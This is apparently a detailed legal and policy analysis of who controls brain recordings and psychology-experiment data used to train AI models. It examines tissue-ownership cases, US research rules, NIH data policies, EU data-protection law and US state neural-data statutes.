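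All three agreements are confidential, and none of them sets a precedent. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it doesn't want to spend years arguing in public with the family of Henrietta Lacks. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much the companies paid, so the next family has neither a ruling nor a price to point to. (A 2013 agreement with the National Institutes of Health gave relatives a say in who can use HeLa genome data, but no payment.)

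The Ultragenyx case could still produce a ruling. The two sides paused it for settlement talks in 2025, and in February 2026 the court restarted it and set pretrial deadlines over the following year. The estate's lawyers, Seeger Weiss, describe the case as still active on their *Henrietta Lacks* page. Ultragenyx (2026) did not list it among its material legal proceedings in its report for the quarter to June, but that may only mean the company does not expect it to cost much.

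Boardman's 2024 decision is therefore the most detailed judgment the litigation has produced. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it, and Boardman did not decide whether Ultragenyx owes anything.

### Who would own a brain recording?

A research participant who claimed to own her EEG recording, and objected to a company training a commercial model on it, would start in a weaker position than Moore did. His cells had at least been part of his body, whereas an EEG file did not exist until a researcher attached electrodes and saved the signal. In that respect it resembles a photograph, which the person pictured does not usually own. A list of choices from a psychology experiment is even less like a part of someone's body.

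Conversion also fits copied data badly because downloading an EEG, unlike taking a car, leaves every other copy in place. And if Moore's cell line was too different from his cells for him to own it, a participant could hardly claim to own the weights of a model trained on many people's recordings.

The idea of a gift suits volunteers who agreed to open sharing. Under the Open Brain Consent template, participants can have their data deleted only before the data enter the database, which is close to how the court in *Catalona* understood withdrawal. A participant's best reply is that she gave the recording for research and a company is using it for something else. *Catalona* does not rule out this argument, although a consent form that also allows commercial products would weaken it.

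Researchers cannot defend their use of data by calling it a gift if the people it came from did not knowingly give it. The patients in Temple University Hospital's EEG collection may never have agreed to donate their recordings, so their position is closer to that of Lacks. An important difference is that doctors made the recordings to treat the patients, whereas Lacks's tissue was cut out for research.

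### What did the researcher have to disclose?

The duty in *Moore* would cover a neurologist who recommends an implant while holding shares in a company that wants to train AI on the implant's signals. It would probably not cover the neurologists who recorded Temple's patients, because another team recovered most of those recordings years later, and the neurologists could not have disclosed a plan that did not yet exist. If other courts follow *Greenberg*, researchers who only study people may not have to disclose their financial interests under this doctrine. A developer who downloads the files has never had a relationship with the participants that could create such a duty.

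### Could a participant sue for breach of contract?

A consent form can be a contract. Maryland's highest court accepted this in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), a case about children in a study of lead paint. If a form promised that only universities would use the data, a participant might be able to sue a university that gave the data to a company.

Suing the company would be harder because it did not sign the form. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), people with Parkinson's disease sued to make a drug company keep supplying an experimental treatment after it had stopped the trial. A federal appeals court refused, finding that their agreements were with the researchers, not the company. A data use agreement does bind the company, but the company usually signs it with the archive. Participants could enforce it only if a court found that it was meant to give them that right.

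They would also have to show that the breach harmed them. The University of Chicago gave Google several years of de-identified patient records to develop software that predicts medical outcomes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, among other claims. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court held that he could not sue in federal court because he had not shown any concrete harm, and nobody had tried to work out which records were his. His case is much closer to AI training on brain data than the tissue disputes are, and it suggests that many participants' claims would fail before a judge considered whether the company had treated them fairly.

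### How far does unjust enrichment reach?

Scientists shared both HeLa cells and open brain data freely for the good of research, and companies later found ways to make money from them. A participant who overcomes the problem of harm could therefore use much of Boardman's reasoning. A developer that downloaded a recording knows it received one. If the recording was free, the developer cannot easily claim to have bought it in good faith. In Maryland, it doesn't matter that the developer and the participant never dealt with each other.

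The lack of a prior relationship may matter elsewhere. In 2009, a federal appeals court applying California law rejected an unjust enrichment claim against Walmart by foreign factory workers because they had no prior relationship with the company. Zyphra, the San Francisco company behind ZUNA, would have good reason to cite that decision if research participants brought a similar claim.

The main difficulty is showing that the company's benefit is unfair. Volunteers will struggle to argue this if they had read that a company might profit and that they would get no share. Temple's patients have a better case because, like the patient in the Restatement's example, they were having the procedure anyway and others later found a valuable use for what it produced. But the doctor in that example sold the blood in secret, whereas an ethics committee approved Temple's project and the university described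 it openly. A company that lawfully obtained recordings without names would also say that, unlike the pharmacy in the other example, it had not broken anyone's privacy rights.

Even a successful claim might be worth very little. Every HeLa cell came from one woman, and Boardman relied on this to distinguish a New York case in which a tyre buyer had sued the makers of chemicals used in rubber. He claimed that they had fixed prices and that the tyre manufacturers had passed the extra cost on to him. The New York court found the connection too weak, and Boardman added that money is much harder than cells to trace through such a chain. A brain recording is easy to trace until training begins, but after that nobody can identify the part of the model that came from one person.

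A court could divide the money equally. Suppose a company made a $10 million profit from a model like BrainWave, and a judge attributed all of it to the recordings and none to the engineers or computers. Each of the 15,997 people recorded would receive about $625. The same profit from a model like Centaur, trained on the choices of 60,092 people, would give them about $166 each. If it came from a speech model tuned on only three people's scans, each would receive more than $3 million. ZUNA is free to download, so there may be no profit from the model itself to divide.

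Lawyers could combine thousands of small claims in a class action. This would be easiest for people from one hospital whom nobody had asked for consent. It would be harder for people from hundreds of pooled studies, because they would have signed different forms, and some might have agreed to a use that was unfair to others.

### Would ownership help?

Supporters of ownership have a good point that it seems inconsistent to let other people and institutions own cells but not the person they came from. In *Moore*, Justice Allen Broussard observed that if a rival company had stolen the cells from UCLA's laboratory, nobody would doubt that UCLA could sue for conversion. Maryland's highest court has likewise accepted that a living cell line can be property.

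Ownership would also give participants bargaining power before training begins. A company would need permission from each owner, who could ask for payment or rule out certain products. If the company went ahead without permission, owners could sue it without having a contract with it, and could ask a court to stop the use as well as award money. These remedies would fill the gaps that Mosk identified, because participants would no longer depend on a doctor's duty to disclose or a university's willingness to enforce an agreement.

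Giving participants ownership of their recordings could severely hinder research. If each of the 7,272 people whose EEGs Shahi and colleagues used had owned their recording, the team would have needed thousands of permissions, some of them from the heirs of people who had died. Researchers could not use recordings from participants whose contact details had been destroyed, even if those participants would all have agreed. A law could apply only to new recordings, but it would not protect people whose data companies already have.

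Another worry is commodification, the sale of something that people think should not be for sale. Research has relied on volunteers who want to help, and a market in brain data would attract people who need the money. The Belmont Report warns against improper rewards for taking part. But companies can already profit from the data, so refusing to pay participants keeps them from sharing in the proceeds without keeping brain data out of the market.

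The strongest objection to ownership is that most people would sign it away. Owners can sell or give up what they own, and a university or headset maker could require them to do so before joining the study or using the device. One person among 16,000 has little power to negotiate because a developer can easily train the model without them. Someone whom researchers want to scan for a hundred hours does have this power, but can already use it to ask for better contract terms, even without ownership.

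Ownership therefore seems a poor way to protect most participants, and fixed penalties would probably help them more. Alaska's genetic privacy law calls a DNA sample and the results of its analysis the property of the person they came from, but it also lets people sue anyone who uses their DNA without consent. If the violator made a profit, the damages are $100,000 on top of any actual loss. A fixed sum solves the problem of tiny shares, and lawmakers could attach the same penalty to a consent requirement for brain data without making the data anyone's property. Courts can also order deletion without deciding who owns a recording. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court relied on constitutional rights to make Emotiv erase a former senator's brain data.

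## What do US research rules allow once names are removed?

US research rules protect people mainly while researchers can tell who they are. Once a brain recording no longer includes names, a university can usually train AI on it without consent or ethics review. A private company that spends its own money often falls outside the rules even if the names are still attached. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, has gone further by treating some AI models as derivatives of the genetic data that trained them and by proposing to restrict access to new brain scans. Both measures address privacy and security, but neither would let participants refuse AI training specifically.

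### Does the Common Rule apply at all?

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). For someone who wants to train a model on existing data, it comes down to five questions:

1. Is this research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates?
2. Could the researcher readily identify the people in the data?
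3. Does an exemption apply?
4. Did the participants give the formal kind of broad consent that the rule describes?
5. Can an ethics committee waive consent?

The rule does not apply if no federal agency is involved or nobody is identifiable. Otherwise, an exemption, broad consent or a waiver can each let the project go ahead without new consent.

The Common Rule usually does not require a start-up that pretrains a model with investors' money to consult an ethics committee, because no federal agency supports the work. (The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for studies that test medical devices.) Even a federally funded training run might not count as research if it only served to build a product, because the rule defines research much as the Belmont Report does. But a company that relies on this definition weakens its own position on consent, because people who agreed to "future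 research" did not agree to a training run that was not research.

A university laboratory with a federal grant has to follow the federal rule on human subjects if its research involves them. The researchers who recorded the San Diego Parkinson's patients were clearly studying human subjects, because they attached electrodes to them. If a laboratory only downloads the files, the rule applies only if the work involves "identifiable private information". De-identified EEG does not normally qualify, because the investigator can't readily work out whose it is. The project then has no human subjects under the regulation, so the laboratory doesn't have to ask for consent or submit the project to an ethics committee.

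Whether a recording counts as identifiable can depend on who holds it. A hospital may replace names with codes and share the recordings without sharing the key. According to an archived NIH page, *FAQs from Applicants*, federal regulators do not consider coded information identifiable when the investigators cannot link it to specific people, directly or through the code. The definition of a human subject also covers only living people. Some of the patients whose EEG Jamshidi and colleagues shared had died, so they would not be human subjects even if the files carried their names.

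Whether data count as identifiable depends largely on the word "readily". The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* reports that privacy advocates doubt the definition protects people well enough, because supposedly anonymous genetic data can be re-identified by matching them with other public databases. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years and to list any techniques that produce identifiable information. If they listed a method of recognizing people by their brain activity, a laboratory that used it on anonymous recordings could again count as studying human subjects.

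### Which studies are exempt?

Even when a hospital researcher can see whose EEG is whose, the project may be exempt from the Common Rule if the data are publicly available, or if the researcher records them without identifiers and does not contact or re-identify anyone. Another exemption covers health information whose use for research already falls under the federal health-privacy rule. A hospital can therefore use recordings from patients' care as training data without asking the patients, although the Common Rule was worded somewhat differently when Temple University built its EEG collection.

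Many psychology experiments are already exempt when they begin. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts brief, harmless tasks with adults who agree in advance, as long as the researcher records the answers anonymously or disclosing them could not reasonably damage anyone. If neither is true, the experiment can still qualify through a limited ethics review. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles and deciding how to divide a small amount of money, which sound much like the experiments in Psych-101.

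People must agree to take part in an exempt experiment, but the researcher does not have to give them all the information that the Common Rule requires in non-exempt studies, including the notice about future use. A participant whose choices trained a model like Centaur may therefore have had no right under the rule to be told about reuse.

### What formal broad consent requires

Researchers had asked for broad consent in a general sense for years before the revised Common Rule gave the term a legal definition, as HHS advisers point out. The legal version is more demanding than a sentence about "future research". Researchers must tell people:

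- the foreseeable risks and benefits, how far the researchers will keep records confidential, and that they can refuse or stop without penalty
- what types of research may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that researchers go on to do
- which data researchers might use, whether they might share them, and what types of institution might receive them
- how long researchers may keep and use the data, even if the answer is indefinitely
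- that they won't hear about specific studies, and might have refused some of them (unless the researchers plan to give details)
- that they may not receive results that matter for their own health
- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm

An ethics committee may not drop any of these. It must also check that each later study falls within what people agreed to.

Few people told only about "research on health and disease" would expect their data to train a general-purpose AI model, so a committee applying this test properly should hesitate to approve that use. The required statement that people might have refused some studies is also unusually frank. But these requirements apply only to identifiable data, so a researcher who removes the names can skip both the detailed description and the committee's check.

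Committees can also waive consent for identifiable data. They must find that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without identifiable data, and that the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants more information afterwards. AI developers will often struggle to show that they need identifiable data, since training a model rarely requires names, but if they remove the names, they no longer need the waiver.

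A committee cannot waive consent for someone who was asked for broad consent and refused. Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* notes that the rule does not define a refusal, so it is unclear whether silence counts. This gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent, because they would then have to keep track of refusals. The ban on waivers covers only identifiable data, so it would not stop someone from removing a refuser's name from a recording and using it.

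### What must new participants hear about reuse and profit?

The revised rule has applied to newly approved studies since 21 January 2019. If a study is not exempt and collects identifiable information, its consent form must normally include one of two statements: that researchers might remove identifiers and then use or share the data for future research without asking participants again, or that nobody will use the data for future research, even without identifiers.

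The promise protects participants more, because it still applies after their names are removed. The warning at least tells people that they will lose control of their data, though not what others might do with it. Both statements refer only to future research, so neither tells participants what happens if a company wants the data for a product. The San Diego patients joined their study too early to be entitled to either statement.

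Where appropriate, researchers must tell participants that their biospecimens, such as blood or tissue, may be used for commercial profit, and whether they will get a share. The Code of Federal Regulations has no matching requirement for information. A volunteer who gives blood and wears an EEG cap in the same study might have to be told about possible profits from the blood but not from the EEG data. Open Brain Consent's template mentions commercial products even though the rule doesn't require it.

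### Effects that ethics committees should not weigh

When a committee reviews a project, it compares the risks with the likely benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it should not count among those risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. One reasonable argument for this rule is that, without it, committee members could block a sound study because they disliked the politics of its likely findings.

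For AI training, however, the instruction excludes from review much of what participants might object to. A committee reviewing a brain foundation model can consider whether it might leak someone's recording, because that is a risk to the person recorded. It should not consider whether a company might later adapt the model to track employees' stress, as in Hanley and colleagues' example. The regulation does not address whether a released model counts as "knowledge", so someone could argue that it is a product and that the instruction does not cover it.

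Committees can still require researchers to tell participants more than the standard list of information when this would meaningfully add to the protection of participants' rights and welfare. A committee could therefore insist that a new consent form mention AI training, even though it cannot reject the study because of its long-range consequences.

### When NIH treats a model as data

Researchers who want human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access archives must sign a data use agreement, and its terms can also cover AI models trained on the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classifies generative AI models trained on such data, and their weights, as "Data Derivatives" under the agreement.

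Researchers may still train these models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models only with collaborators NIH has also approved, and may not keep them after the project closes. Those who need more time can apply to renew the project. The notice also reminds researchers not to paste the genetic data into public AI tools.

NIH decided that, at least under its own agreement, the effort of training a model does not free it from the conditions on the data. Developers, by contrast, usually treat a model as their own new work, and the court in *Moore* thought that the scientists' effort had turned a patient's cells into something different. If Temple University's EEG data had come with NIH's terms, Zyphra could not have released ZUNA for anyone to download, and would have had to delete it at the end of the project.

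This precedent is narrow, however. The notice covers generative models trained on controlled-access genetic data, and does not mention brain recordings or models that only classify them. Its purpose is also limited to preventing data leaks. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published that May, explains that models may memorize and leak their training data. A developer who could prevent leaks would have a good argument for releasing the model, even if participants hated its purpose.

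NIH called the limits on sharing and keeping models a temporary pause and promised further guidance. Harvard Medical School's running list of policy changes, updated in November 2026, includes no final guidance, so the pause still seems to be in force.

A workable middle course may be for an archive to let people send recordings to a brain foundation model instead of downloading its weights. Geneticists use imputation servers in a similar way, to fill in missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing the rest with a panel of other people's data. In December 2025, NIH (2025) asked for views on letting approved researchers build such servers from controlled-access data, provided that they guard against attacks and that a federal agency funds or runs the server. Outsiders could use the server without holding a copy of it.

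### The proposal to restrict new brain scans

The same document contains a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy for all NIH-funded research that generates human data. It lists 11 types of data that researchers would have to protect, including genomes, personal health data, individual-level clinical trial data and "imaging data of the human face or head regions". Researchers could normally share these only through an archive that reviews each request instead of just asking users to register. The archive would also have to check who is asking, meet a recognized security standard and restrict sharing with "countries of concern" such as China and Russia.

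Researchers could still share the data openly, without controls, if participants had explicitly agreed to this and the institution then judged that it posed "very low risk". Another exception covers sharing that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorizes. NIH would not require anyone to restrict data that were already public when the policy took effect, although it wants institutions to assess the risk.

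Most participants would probably agree to share their data if asked. *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute* (Addis, Glube and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 33 studies in which sharing was optional, more than 98% of 2,912 participants agreed to share their data for unspecified future use. However, this evidence comes from one institute in a geriatric hospital, and agreeing to unspecified future use is not the same as agreeing to publication without controls or to commercial AI training.

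Comments closed on 18 March 2026. In late November the draft was still under consideration, according to Harvard Medical School.

### Why many neuroscientists object

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. In one, OpenNeuro warned that the draft policy could "collapse the open neuroimaging ecosystem". It mainly objected that the draft treats all images of the head alike, even if the face has been removed. The draft specifically names functional imaging, although functional MRI does not show facial features clearly enough to reconstruct a face.

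OpenNeuro proposed three levels of access instead. Access to raw scans that show the face would be controlled. Scans with the face removed could be open if they met set criteria. Statistical maps and types of scan that never capture a face would be open by default. OpenNeuro also pointed out that NIH had not defined "very low risk", so cautious universities would probably restrict everything.

FABBS, a federation of 34 scientific societies, raised similar concerns in *Public Comment from the Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences* (2026). It objected that the draft does not distinguish identified from de-identified data. The security standard cited in the draft has 110 controls, which FABBS considers right for national secrets but excessive for most research. FABBS also worried that researchers would recruit fewer participants to cover the cost, making their findings less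 reliable.

The University of Pittsburgh told NIH that one computing environment that meets the standard would cost $1 million to $3 million over its first five years, and that a project with three users would pay more than $32,000 a year to work in it. These costs might lead a small university to give up on such research, though a large one might manage them.

Mariam Aly, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, told The Transmitter (*Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy*, 2026) that NIH's proposal seemed like "a reaction to a problem that doesn't exist". OpenNeuro likewise argued against restricting data on the basis of what AI might one day infer from a brain scan, because the evidence for such inferences about individuals is weak. OpenNeuro reads the studies it cites fairly, but nobody can recall an open dataset if the methods improve. The case for waiting is stronger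 for data that an archive can still withdraw.

### The case for the draft

NIH wrote the draft partly to follow federal security directives, including a Justice Department rule that restricts foreign adversaries' access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a national-security think tank, backed this concern by citing Chinese firms such as BGI Group, which offer cheap genome sequencing while helping to build a state-funded collection of genetic samples. This example is much more persuasive for genomes than for brain scans with the faces removed.

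Kayte Spector-Bagdady of the University of Michigan gave NIH a better argument for treating brain data cautiously. She noted that AI has made it much easier to re-identify people by combining datasets. She therefore suggested that any judgement that data are anonymous should expire after a set time, and that institutions should then reassess the risk. She also argued that controlled access need not favour rich universities, because researchers who can analyse data on a secure NIH platform don't need expensive servers of their own.

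Controlled access also means that somebody reads each request and can compare it with what participants agreed to, which matters more for consent. This review can't prevent every leak, as the UK Biobank case shows, because the people who exported the data worked at approved institutions. But an archive that keeps a list of users can at least start its investigation there.

However, participants may not see government control as protection. One anonymous commenter, a former biomedical researcher who had taken part in studies, told NIH that the proposal had led them to revoke consent for research on their medical records. The commenter feared that other federal agencies, including the Justice Department, could access data in federally managed archives.

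### Which data would stay open?

The draft does not mention EEG, and its categories fit brain and behavioural data unevenly. Its definitions suggest the following results for new data from NIH-funded studies, unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the institution found the risk very low:

| Data | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MRI and fMRI scans of the head | Controlled, even with the face removed | The definition includes functional imaging |
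| EEG from healthy volunteers | Probably open | A voltage trace is not a "visual representation" of the head |
| EEG with a diagnosis or medication record | Probably controlled | It would count as personal health data |
| Recordings from implanted electrodes | Probably controlled | They usually come from patients, often in clinical trials |
| Choices in a basic psychology experiment | Probably open | No listed category clearly fits |
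| Choices linked to diagnoses or symptom scores | Probably controlled | They describe a person's mental health |

The entry for healthy volunteers' EEG is the least certain, because the definition of personal health data includes "bodily functions" and "test results". The possibility of recognizing someone from their EEG would not by itself make it a biometric identifier, because that category covers only data enrolled in a biometric system. The answer for psychology experiments depends on a recent change at NIH. It used to classify many basic experiments as clinical trials, which would have brought participants' choices under the draft, but FABBS says it has stopped.

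In the draft, NIH expects researchers to consider controls even for unlisted data, for instance if the consent form limits later use or the data reveal something stigmatizing. If volunteers had agreed only to academic research, their EEG should therefore not go into an open archive. This part of the draft comes closest to protecting what participants agreed to, but it leaves the decision to the institution.

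The draft would therefore restrict fMRI scans but leave open much of the EEG data that developers use for models such as ZUNA and REVE. It would not exclude companies from controlled archives, and it has no rule on what happens to a model after training. AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, asked NIH to explicitly support AI development inside controlled-access environments. The 2025 notice on generative models covers only genetic data, so a company approved to use brain scans could publish the weights of a model trained on them unless the archive's own agreement forbade it.

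## What do data-protection and neural-data laws add?

EU law protects many recordings that US research rules do not cover, because replacing participants' names with codes does not normally end the protection. But it also lets researchers reuse data broadly, so participants' protection depends heavily on whether AI training counts as scientific research. That is still unsettled for commercial general-purpose models. New US laws on neural data protect research participants less, since they mainly cover people who buy products such as EEG headsets. Chile's Supreme Court was stricter, ruling that a headset maker needed a customer's specific consent to use his brain data for research, even if it had anonymised the data.

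### Which recordings does EU law cover?

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about a person who is or could be identified. A hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the key still holds personal data and needs a legal basis for using them. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, a laboratory that receives coded files without the key is usually not doing human-subjects research.

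Data-protection law may treat a company that receives the coded files differently from the hospital. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The organization that collected the data must still inform people of who will receive their data.

This ruling may not help developers who use open archives. Anyone can download an open file, and an EEG that is anonymous to one developer could be recognizable to another who has a second recording of the same person. EU governments took a similar view in their June draft of GDPR amendments, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under that draft, coded data can become personal for both the sender and the recipient when somebody makes them available to people who can identify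 the person.

The GDPR also has geographical limits. It covers organizations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It may therefore not cover a San Francisco company that downloads a European volunteer's scan from a US archive.

### Why research gets special treatment

Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organization that collected personal data for one purpose may normally use them for another only if the two purposes are compatible. Research is exempt from this test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, explains how the exemption works in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, published for consultation in April 2026.

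If a university recorded EEGs to study sleep and now wants to use them to study ageing, the law presumes that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The presumption also applies if the university passes the recordings to a company for the company's own research. It doesn't apply to a developer who wants research data for something other than research, who therefore has to pass the compatibility test.

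Developers also need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, a public-interest task set out in law, or a "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their aims against people's interests and rights. According to the EDPB, genuine research carries significant weight in that balance, even when a company does it for profit.

Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research. The GDPR's preamble includes information about someone's physiological state in health data, so even a healthy volunteer's EEG may qualify. A list of choices from a gambling experiment usually would not, unless it came with a diagnosis. Another justification is that people have clearly made their sensitive data public themselves, but this would be hard to apply to a scan that a researcher uploaded.

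### Consent to an area of research

The EDPB accepts broad consent, but researchers must name a field, such as cancer medicine, or an expected result, such as better treatments. Telling participants only that their data will be used for "scientific research" is not enough. Open Brain Consent's public form, which allows research on any topic, would probably fail this test as a basis for using personal data. Its GDPR edition, which is limited to medical and cognitive neuroscience, fits much better.

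Before each project, the organization should also check whether participants would reasonably expect their data to be used for it, and ask for consent again if they would not. Training a general-purpose model could easily fail this check, even if participants had agreed to the use of their data in medical neuroscience.

Because broad consent leaves the exact purpose open, the EDPB wants organizations to compensate with other safeguards. In its example, a network of university hospitals asks patients for permission to share data from their treatment over the next five years, and then has to ask again. An ethics committee reviews every project, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about the projects. An archive that lets people download files without an account can offer very few of these safeguards.

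Payment can also make consent invalid. The EDPB does not object to compensating participants for lost wages, but consent is less likely to be freely given if the payment is a significant part of someone's regular income. This could affect people who rely on paid online studies for much of their living.

### Two meanings of "I consent"

Research ethics requires consent to take part in a study, but under the GDPR consent is only one of several possible legal bases for using the data. European universities often rely on another basis, though participants may assume that their signature on the consent form is what permits the use. For example, a university can ask people to consent to the experiment and rely on a law about public research for everything it does with the recordings.

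Participants may notice the difference only when they change their minds. If the university relied on consent and a participant withdraws it, the university must stop using the data and then delete or anonymize them, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. If it relied on the public interest, participants can object, but the university can reject the objection if the research is necessary for a public task. It can also refuse to erase data if erasing them would seriously impair the research.

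The EDPB allows researchers to put both requests for consent on one form as long as people can tell them apart. A form would be more useful if it also told participants which legal basis the university would rely on, because that determines whether "you can withdraw at any time" applies to their data.

### Does training a commercial model count as research?

The EDPB suggests six factors for deciding whether work is genuinely scientific:

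- a methodical and systematic approach
- respect for the field's ethical standards
- results that others can check and that the researchers share
- qualified researchers who work independently
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in a new way

Work that meets all six is presumed to be research, and otherwise the organization has to justify calling it research. In one example, an AI start-up works with a university to study bias in generative models. They pass an ethics review and publish a peer-reviewed paper, so their project counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing does not qualify.

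Many brain foundation models fall between these examples. If a European company did what Zyphra did with ZUNA, its published paper, freely available weights and scientific aims would help its case. Its case could be weaker on ethical standards, which include respect for participants' consent and some form of oversight, because a company working from open files may have checked neither. A company that trained a similar model in secret and published nothing would struggle to meet several of the factors.

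Building a product can be part of research. The EDPB gives the example of an institute that collected social media posts to study a dialect and now wants to use them to develop a spelling app. Developing the app counts as further research because the institute will then use it to study how people's writing improves.

A developer could therefore train a model as research and later sell products based on it. The products might not count as research, but by then the developer no longer needs the recordings. Participants' data are used mainly during training, the stage that is easiest to call scientific.

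UK law is more generous to companies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial and whoever funds it. A company with a clear research question could probably meet this test without satisfying all six of the EDPB's factors. The Act also allows consent to an area of research when nobody can fully identify the purposes at the start. Seeking such consent must be consistent with recognized ethical standards, and where the research purposes allow, people must be able to consent to only part of the research. A separate choice about AI training would fit this last condition well.

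### Does the law still apply to the finished model?

If a model's weights count as personal data, the GDPR applies to everyone who uses them. In *Opinion 28/2024*, from December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, a developer must show that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or that the model could reveal such data in response to a query, even by accident. The developer must take into account all the means that someone might reasonably use.

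Whether a model is anonymous also affects what happens after unlawful training. Authorities can fine the developer and, in some cases, order it to delete the model. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, so the earlier violation does not make that use unlawful. A company that ignored participants' consent might therefore face a penalty for the training while its customers lawfully kept using the model.

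The EDPB's opinion did not examine the special rules for health data or whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Both matter for brain recordings. The board is still working on general guidelines about anonymity, and in April 2026 it announced that it had created a team to finish them faster (EDPB, 2026).

### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* notes that the proposal would give the GDPR its first explicit definition of scientific research.

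The Commission also wanted a new article confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the country chairing the negotiations proposed dropping the article because data-protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis. Several EU governments also disliked singling out one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies. Governments had restored the article by 21 October, when they agreed on the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

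Under that position, developers would not need consent to train on personal data, but would still have to weigh people's interests, apply safeguards and respect their right to object (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The privacy campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in the headline of *AI* (2026).

For brain data, though, the change might make little difference. Developers could use health data without a further justification only if the data had ended up in the training set incidentally. They would have to remove any health data they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. A company that deliberately collects patients' EEGs could not rely on this exception. The new article would be more useful to developers training AI on data from ordinary psychology experiments, where participants' choices reveal nothing about their health.

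None of this is law yet. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate.

### Health records without consent

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will also make patients' data available for AI training without their prior consent. Companies and researchers will be able to apply for most kinds of electronic health data from March 2029, and for the rest, such as genomic data, from March 2031. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms as part of health-related research.

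A public body will review each application. Successful applicants will work in a secure environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. Someone will have to decide whether a trained model meets that condition, as UK Biobank must for its own platform. The law also forbids some uses, including advertising and decisions about people's insurance or jobs. UK Biobank's consent form had no comparable list, and including one might have prevented much of the argument about insurers.

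Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. But opting out does not affect projects that already have a permit, and countries can make exceptions for some public-interest uses. The regulation does not guarantee a separate choice about AI, so someone who wants to help cancer researchers but not AI developers may have to allow both uses or neither. Still, this is more control than Temple University Hospital's patients appear to have had over their EEGs.

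### How US states protect neural data

Some US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. The first four define it differently:

| State and year | What the law covers | What a company must do | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Get consent | Covers only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California, 2024 | The same measurements | Let people limit some uses | Excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data |
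| Montana, 2025 | Data from devices that record the nervous system | Get consent, and separate consent for new uses | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord | Get consent | Excludes other nerves |

Colorado's definition fits AI training poorly, because a developer who pretrains a model on thousands of EEGs usually isn't trying to identify anyone. Montana's law comes closest to requiring renewed consent, since a company must ask again before using data beyond the main purpose of its product. Connecticut also makes companies disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, though a model trained only on EEG would not obviously count as one.

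None of these definitions fits a psychology experiment well. A participant's choice between two slot machines is a record of behaviour, and California's definition explicitly excludes information inferred from such records.

At the federal level, three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and to recommend protections. The bill itself would not give participants new rights, but the study could lead to a later law that does.

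### Why research participants are left out

These are state consumer laws, and lawmakers have generally exempted universities, non-profit organizations or data from federally regulated research because they assumed that research rules already protected participants. But both the research rules and the state laws mostly stop applying once researchers de-identify the data. A company that downloads de-identified recordings can fall outside both if it meets conditions such as committing not to re-identify anyone.

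People with brain implants are among the most exposed. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight* describes J. Galen Buckwalter, a paralysed man who had 384 electrodes inserted in his brain in 2024 for a study at the California Institute of Technology. As the research progressed, he began to worry that his consent form included little about protecting his data. He also could not obtain the recordings, which he wanted to share with a professor who was using a language model and Buckwalter's writings to build a virtual copy of him.

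The federal health-privacy law may not cover recordings from a study either. Kristen Mathews, a lawyer who specializes in neural data, told The Record that it covers only certain information in a person's medical record. Participants therefore depend largely on their consent forms, which differ between universities.

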